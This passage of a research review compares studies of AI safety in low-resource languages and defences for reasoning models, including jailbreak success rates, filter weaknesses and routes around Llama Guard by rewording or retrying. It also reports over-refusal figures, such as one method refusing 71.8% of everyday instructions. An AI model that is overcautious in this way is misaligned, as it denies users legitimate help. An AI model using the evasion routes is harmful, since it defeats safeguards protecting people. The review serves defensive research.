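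A weak signal doesn't explain every failure. In a later test, the researchers added the direction only for prompts that a small classifier labelled harmful. Of the harmful requests that Qwen still failed to refuse, 67.8% had been labelled correctly, so Qwen failed on them even with the direction added. For Gemma, the figure was only 6.3%, so almost all of its remaining failures were on requests the classifier had missed.

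Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less transfer from English. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7B Mistral model in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated a direction *d* in the same way for each language, and measured how much of the English one reappeared in the others:

retained share = (*d*(English) · *d*(other)) ÷ (*d*(English) · *d*(English)) × 100%

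If *d*(English) is (4, 3) and *d*(other) is (1, 1), the retained share is (4 + 3) ÷ (16 + 9) = 28%. A negative share means harmful prompts score lower than safe ones along the English direction. The share was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%.

The choice of languages can't explain the disagreement, because both teams tested Swahili and Amharic in the same Qwen and Llama models:

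| Model and language | Harmful requests refused, Aziz and colleagues (%) | English signal retained, Oppong and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 22.9 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic | 4.4 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 38.6 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Amharic | 9.8 | −7.4 |

The results differ partly because the teams measured different things. Aziz and colleagues checked whether harmful prompts scored higher than harmless ones, while Oppong and colleagues measured the size of the difference. A small but consistent difference would therefore count as success in the first study and near-failure in the second. This can't explain the negative shares, though, which mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average.

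The choice of safe prompts probably matters more. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless prompts into every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from different collections, such as parallel English and Twi texts for Twi, so their measure reflects other differences between the collections as well as harmfulness. They also used a direction derived from English alone, and a different layer of each model.

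Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they changed the signal and saw refusals change. Oppong and colleagues only observed activations and describe their results as correlational. They also suggest that models encode harmful ideas without this triggering a refusal, so the two teams' explanations are more similar than the papers' titles imply.

Detection may still be weaker in low-resource languages than Aziz and colleagues' test suggests. Their harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell from requests for help with a crime. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that models' representations of harmfulness get worse in lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts are harder to tell from harmful ones.

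A reasoning model's trace can show which of the two failures occurred. If the trace describes a request as dangerous in English and the answer then complies in Nepali, the model detected the harm but didn't act on it. *ACTR* shows examples of this in Korean and Thai, but doesn't report how many of its safe traces described the request as dangerous and how many merely contained nothing harmful.

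## What reduces harmful output in reasoning models?

Several methods sharply cut harmful output in small open models, and the best of them reduce reasoning accuracy only slightly. Deliberative alignment and small sets of safety examples change how a model reasons about a request. Other methods make the model decide before it reasons, correct the first steps of its reasoning trace, extend safety training to more languages, or put filters around the model. Researchers have tested most of these methods only against ready-made attacks, and have tested the multilingual ones mainly on models that don't write a reasoning trace.

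### Deciding before the trace begins

A crude remedy is to stop the model from reasoning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three distilled R1 models in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*. In the 7B model, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 70.9% to 3.1%, but accuracy on competition mathematics also fell, from 50.0% to 19.3%. Their own method, PreSafe, trains the model to decide whether to refuse before it writes a reasoning trace. It is meant to keep the safety of direct answers without losing the accuracy gained from reasoning.

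The training signal comes from a safer model:

1. The researchers send requests to a "teacher", such as a distilled model with its trace switched off, and record which ones it refuses.
2. They train a small classifier to predict these refusals. For any new request, it gives a probability of refusal, *q*.
3. They run the reasoning model on the request alone and average its last-layer activations. A temporary add-on turns this average into the model's own probability of refusal, *p*.
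4. Training brings *p* closer to *q*. It also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to answer harmless ones with a trace.

The penalty for a mismatch is:

penalty = −[*q* × ln *p* + (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

If *q* is 90%, the penalty is 2.08 when *p* is 10% and 0.33 when *p* is 90%. To reduce the penalty, the model has to represent how dangerous a request is before it writes the first word of its trace. The researchers discard the classifier and the add-on after training, so the finished model runs at its normal speed.

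The table shows the range of attack success rates across six models with 4B to 14B parameters, trained on about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless English requests.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated jailbreak (PAIR) | 44.4–69.1 | 0.0–3.7 |
| Added string of characters | 26.2–52.5 | 0.0–6.1 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 61.6–88.7 | 0.0–3.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 26.0–67.0 | 2.9–7.1 |
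| WildJailbreak | 51.2–64.4 | 14.0–24.8 |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for only a small part of the improvement on WildJailbreak. Training without the penalty lowered the 7B distilled model's rate from 64.4% to 53.6%, while training with it lowered the rate to 18.8%.

Chen and colleagues measured false refusals on 500 everyday instructions. The models refused 4.0% to 16.8% of them before training and 7.0% to 13.8% after, and the rate rose in four of the six models. The high rates before training suggest that the judge also counted some unhelpful responses that were not refusals. R2D, the safety-reasoning method that made Qwen3-8B much harder to attack in the tests by Mao and colleagues, made the same model refuse 71.8% of the instructions, so much of its protection may be general caution.

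PreSafe had little consistent effect on reasoning. The 7B model lost four points on competition mathematics, about one problem in 30, and gained slightly on two other tests. When each model learned from its own direct answers, the 14B model lost 7.4 points on competition mathematics and the 8B model gained 7.3.

Deciding early whether a request is harmful may work less well when the request is disguised. OpenAI's o1 could decode a request in its reasoning trace and then recognise it as harmful, but a PreSafe model has to judge the request before decoding it. Chen and colleagues did not test encoded requests or other languages, and their classifier uses an English text model.

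### Steering the first few steps

A developer can also let the model reason and step in only when the trace becomes unsafe. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six open reasoning models that handle images and text. Its method, SafeThink, uses Meta's Llama Guard 3 to score the trace from −1 to 1 after each step. If the score falls below 0, the system discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again.

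The table compares SafeThink with simpler defences. An attack counted as successful if any of three attempts produced a harmful trace or answer. The figures are averages across models, and accuracy was measured on mathematics problems with images.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| Empty trace | 31.1 | 54.4 |
| Fixed safety phrase at the start | 31.8 | 60.9 |
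| SafeThink | 5.3 | 63.5 |

SafeThink added about 0.3 seconds to an average response time of 7.6 seconds.

Correcting the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough to prevent harmful output. When Ghosal and colleagues allowed corrections only in the first few steps, the attack success rate dropped steeply and then levelled off. They attribute this to early steps setting the plan for the rest of the trace. Once the model accepts a harmful request, each later step builds on that decision, and a safe step becomes very unlikely.

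A sampling test supports this. Under a jailbreak, the researchers generated up to 20 candidates for the next step, and even the safest scored below the threshold. With the corrective phrase, two candidates were enough to reach it. For example, suppose a step has a 1% chance of being safe without the phrase and a 70% chance with it. Twenty tries without the phrase would produce at least one safe step 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰), compared with 91% for two tries with it (1 − 0.3²).

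The researchers did not test correcting only the later steps, so the experiment does not show that late correction would fail. Early steps may also matter less in models such as GPT-OSS-20B, where Yamaguchi and colleagues saw the outcome settle gradually.

It is unclear how often SafeThink refuses harmless requests, because mathematics problems rarely look dangerous enough to trigger a correction. A stricter threshold of 0.3 lowered accuracy by about four points in two models. The results may also be somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the corrective phrase using 500 samples from the same four benchmarks they used for testing.

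Yang's safe thinking intervention steers the reasoning trace from its first words. It adds the marker that opens a trace to the user's message, followed by a sentence stating that the model will check the request and refuse if it is unsafe. The model then continues from this sentence as if it had generated it. Attackers exploit the same tendency when they write the start of a model's turn.

For Qwen3-8B, the intervention cut the success rate of the attack that searches for fluent wording from 40.2% to 0.0% on AdvBench. A plain instruction to answer safely cut it only to 21.5%, but on the closed models this instruction worked nearly as well as the intervention. The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, are hard to interpret because the intervention left the same attack's success rate at 97% on AdvBench but cut it from 97.1% to 33.3% on HarmBench.

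Explicit safety checks appeared in 69% of Qwen3's traces with the intervention and in none without it. Yang did not measure false refusals or reasoning accuracy.

### Safety training in more languages

A multilingual remedy has to change the final answer as well as the reasoning trace. In their work on ACTR, Zhang and colleagues warn that training on final answers alone does not ensure that a safe judgement in the trace carries over to the answer. ACTR rewards agreement between the two.

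One obstacle is the shortage of safety examples in most languages. Language models often refuse to translate English examples that contain harmful text. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids these refusals with templates. A model replaces the harmful words in a request with labelled blanks, translates the rest and fills in the blanks in the new language. Filling the same blanks with harmless words produces a matching safe request, which helps train models not to refuse too much. The method turned 2,500 English requests into more than a million training prompts in 44 languages. A separate test set covers 60 languages.

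The researchers trained four instruction-following models first on refusals and helpful answers, and then on pairs of the models' own responses, with one response in each pair better than the other. The table shows the rates before and after both stages. The first two columns are averages across languages on prompts derived from HarmBench.

| Model | Harmful output (%) | False refusals (%) | School mathematics, correct (%) |
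|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Harmful output fell almost as much in languages absent from the training as in those it covered. But every model lost 7 to 16 points in mathematics, which would be a serious drawback for a reasoning model. The researchers suspect this loss came from the quality of the general instructions they mixed into the training data. Some of the false refusals may be reasonable, because human raters agreed that a prompt labeled harmless was harmless only 65% of the time.

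The test prompts came from the same template method as the training prompts, which may have made the gains look larger. On a separate multilingual test of toxic text, two of the models improved and two got slightly worse.

Self-distillation needs no example answers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The student, which is the model being trained, sees a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher sees the same request along with its English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

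The method gives more weight to tokens on which the teacher is confident and the student disagrees:

weight = teacher's confidence × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

When the teacher's confidence in a token is 0.9, the token's weight is 0.72 if the student gives it a 20% chance and 0.045 if the student gives it a 95% chance. Training therefore concentrates on the words that begin a refusal, where the teacher and student are most likely to differ.

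Qin and colleagues trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested in ten languages. On MultiJail, Llama-3-8B's average failure rate fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not a training language, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. General knowledge stayed the same and mathematics improved slightly. The main tests did not measure how often the model refused harmless requests.

The results for Qwen3-8B were weaker. Its average failure rate fell from 21.7% to about 10%, and its Swahili failure rate fell from 94.9% to 63.8% in the better of two versions. This measure counts invalid answers as failures, and 57.1% of the Swahili answers were invalid, while only 6.7% were unsafe. The model reasoned safely in English and then could not write a usable answer in Swahili. Part of the drop in Swahili failures may therefore reflect better Swahili rather than more refusals.

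If a model reasons in the user's language, developers may also need to translate the traces in its safety examples. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, Al Sahili reports a small experiment from a January 2026 training programme, using a distilled 1.5B R1 model and the STAR-1 safety examples. The share of safe responses on StrongREJECT, averaged over English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi, was:

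- no safety training: 37.4%
- English examples: 66.0%
- translated prompts with English traces: 80.5%
- translated prompts and traces: 82.6%

Al Sahili concludes that translating the traces matters, but translating the prompts brought a gain of 14.5 points, and translating the traces added 2.1. If each version answered all 313 requests in five languages, the margin of error for the 2.1-point gain is about 2.7 points, so that gain could be due to chance. The experiment didn't test languages outside the training data, false refusals or reasoning accuracy.

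Aziz and colleagues strengthen the weak harmfulness signal of requests in low-resource languages while the model is answering, without retraining it. A small classifier, tuned with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the language, decides whether to add or remove the harmfulness direction. Across three models, this increased the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 34.1 to 54.5 percentage points and did not affect general knowledge.

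The classifier's performance in languages it was not tuned on depends on the model. For Gemma, tuning on one low-resource language worked almost as well for the others (F1 was 0.91 in both cases). For Llama, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.63.

Methods that copy a model's behaviour in English to other languages assume that the model is relatively safe in English, which was not true of the Grok and DeepSeek models in the Stanford study by Zhang and colleagues. Developers of such models could instead copy behaviour from a language in which the model is safer. Qin and colleagues tried this with Chinese on Qwen3-8B and found it almost as effective as using English.

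### Filters and limits outside the model

A filter can block a harmful answer even if the model fails to refuse. An input filter checks the request, and an output filter checks the answer, the trace or both. But the filter has to work in the language of the text it checks. If a model reasons safely in English and then gives a harmful answer in Nepali, a filter that checks only the trace will miss the harmful answer.

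*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* shows how uneven filters can be. The researchers, some of whom work for a company that builds moderation systems, tested open classifiers on hate speech in 11 languages. The hateful statements contained no slurs or overt insults, and the harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example by quoting it to condemn it.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed (%) | Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged (%) | PolyGuard, hate missed (%) | PolyGuard, harmless flagged (%) |
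|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6 | 26.2 | 0.7 | 60.7 |
| Polish | 18.6 | 31.1 | 2.9 | 63.9 |
| Arabic | 63.4 | 28.7 | 15.9 | 69.0 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1 | 19.9 | 40.0 | 56.7 |

PolyGuard misses less hate in Arabic and Hindi mainly because it flags more statements of every kind, including harmless ones. Given one hateful and one harmless statement, both classifiers ranked the hateful one higher only 59% of the time in Arabic and 54% in Hindi, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the threshold would therefore mostly exchange missed hate for false alarms. Increasing Qwen3Guard's size from 0.6B to 8B parameters raised its average score from 65% to 81% in the other nine languages but hardly changed it in Arabic and Hindi.

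Arabic and Hindi are not among the least resourced languages, and PolyGuard was trained on both. The Hindi result suggests that an unusual script alone might weaken a filter. However, these classifiers were built to judge requests to a language model, and they may do better on plain requests for dangerous instructions.

Output filters can also rely too much on the request. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, the best classifiers often missed harmful responses to prompts that looked safe. They were also more likely to flag safe responses when the prompt was harmful. Both errors matter for jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks make a harmful request look innocent, and a filter that flags refusals blocks the response the developer wants.

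Refusing to accept response prefixes works equally well in every language, because the service rejects the supplied text regardless of its content. But it does not stop translated requests or imitation reasoning in an ordinary message, and it prevents developers from using prefixes for legitimate purposes. Hiding the reasoning trace keeps users from seeing harmful reasoning but does not change the final answer.

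### Do the remedies hold against attackers who adapt?

A defence can look strong only because the attacker has not tried to get around it. Chen and colleagues tested PreSafe with ready-made jailbreaks that did not target their trained models. Ghosal and colleagues used fixed benchmarks, and Yang does not report attacks designed to defeat the safe thinking intervention. An attacker who knew about SafeThink could look for wording that Llama Guard rates as safe. In tests of SafeThink, GPT-4 judged about 10% of the responses that scored above the threshold to be unsafe.

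Attackers may succeed more often simply by retrying. SafeThink's 5.3% attack success rate allows three attempts per request. If attempts were independent and every request had the same chance, that would mean a success rate of about 1.8% per attempt and about 60% over 50 attempts. Successful attacks usually cluster on certain requests, so the real figure for 50 attempts is probably lower. More random sampling also helped attackers against PreSafe, whose attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose markedly at temperatures above 0.8.

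The multilingual methods have had easier tests, mostly on single translated requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* leaves testing against attackers who revise their prompts to future work, but its tests of existing models show why such attackers matter. Apertus-v1.5-8B gave harmful answers to 1.8% of locally adapted HarmBench requests, and to 24.6% of such requests when they were placed inside stock jailbreak prompts.

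In a harder test of commercial filters, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's automated search for universal jailbreaks. Both combine filters with safety training, so the result does not show how much the filters protect on their own.
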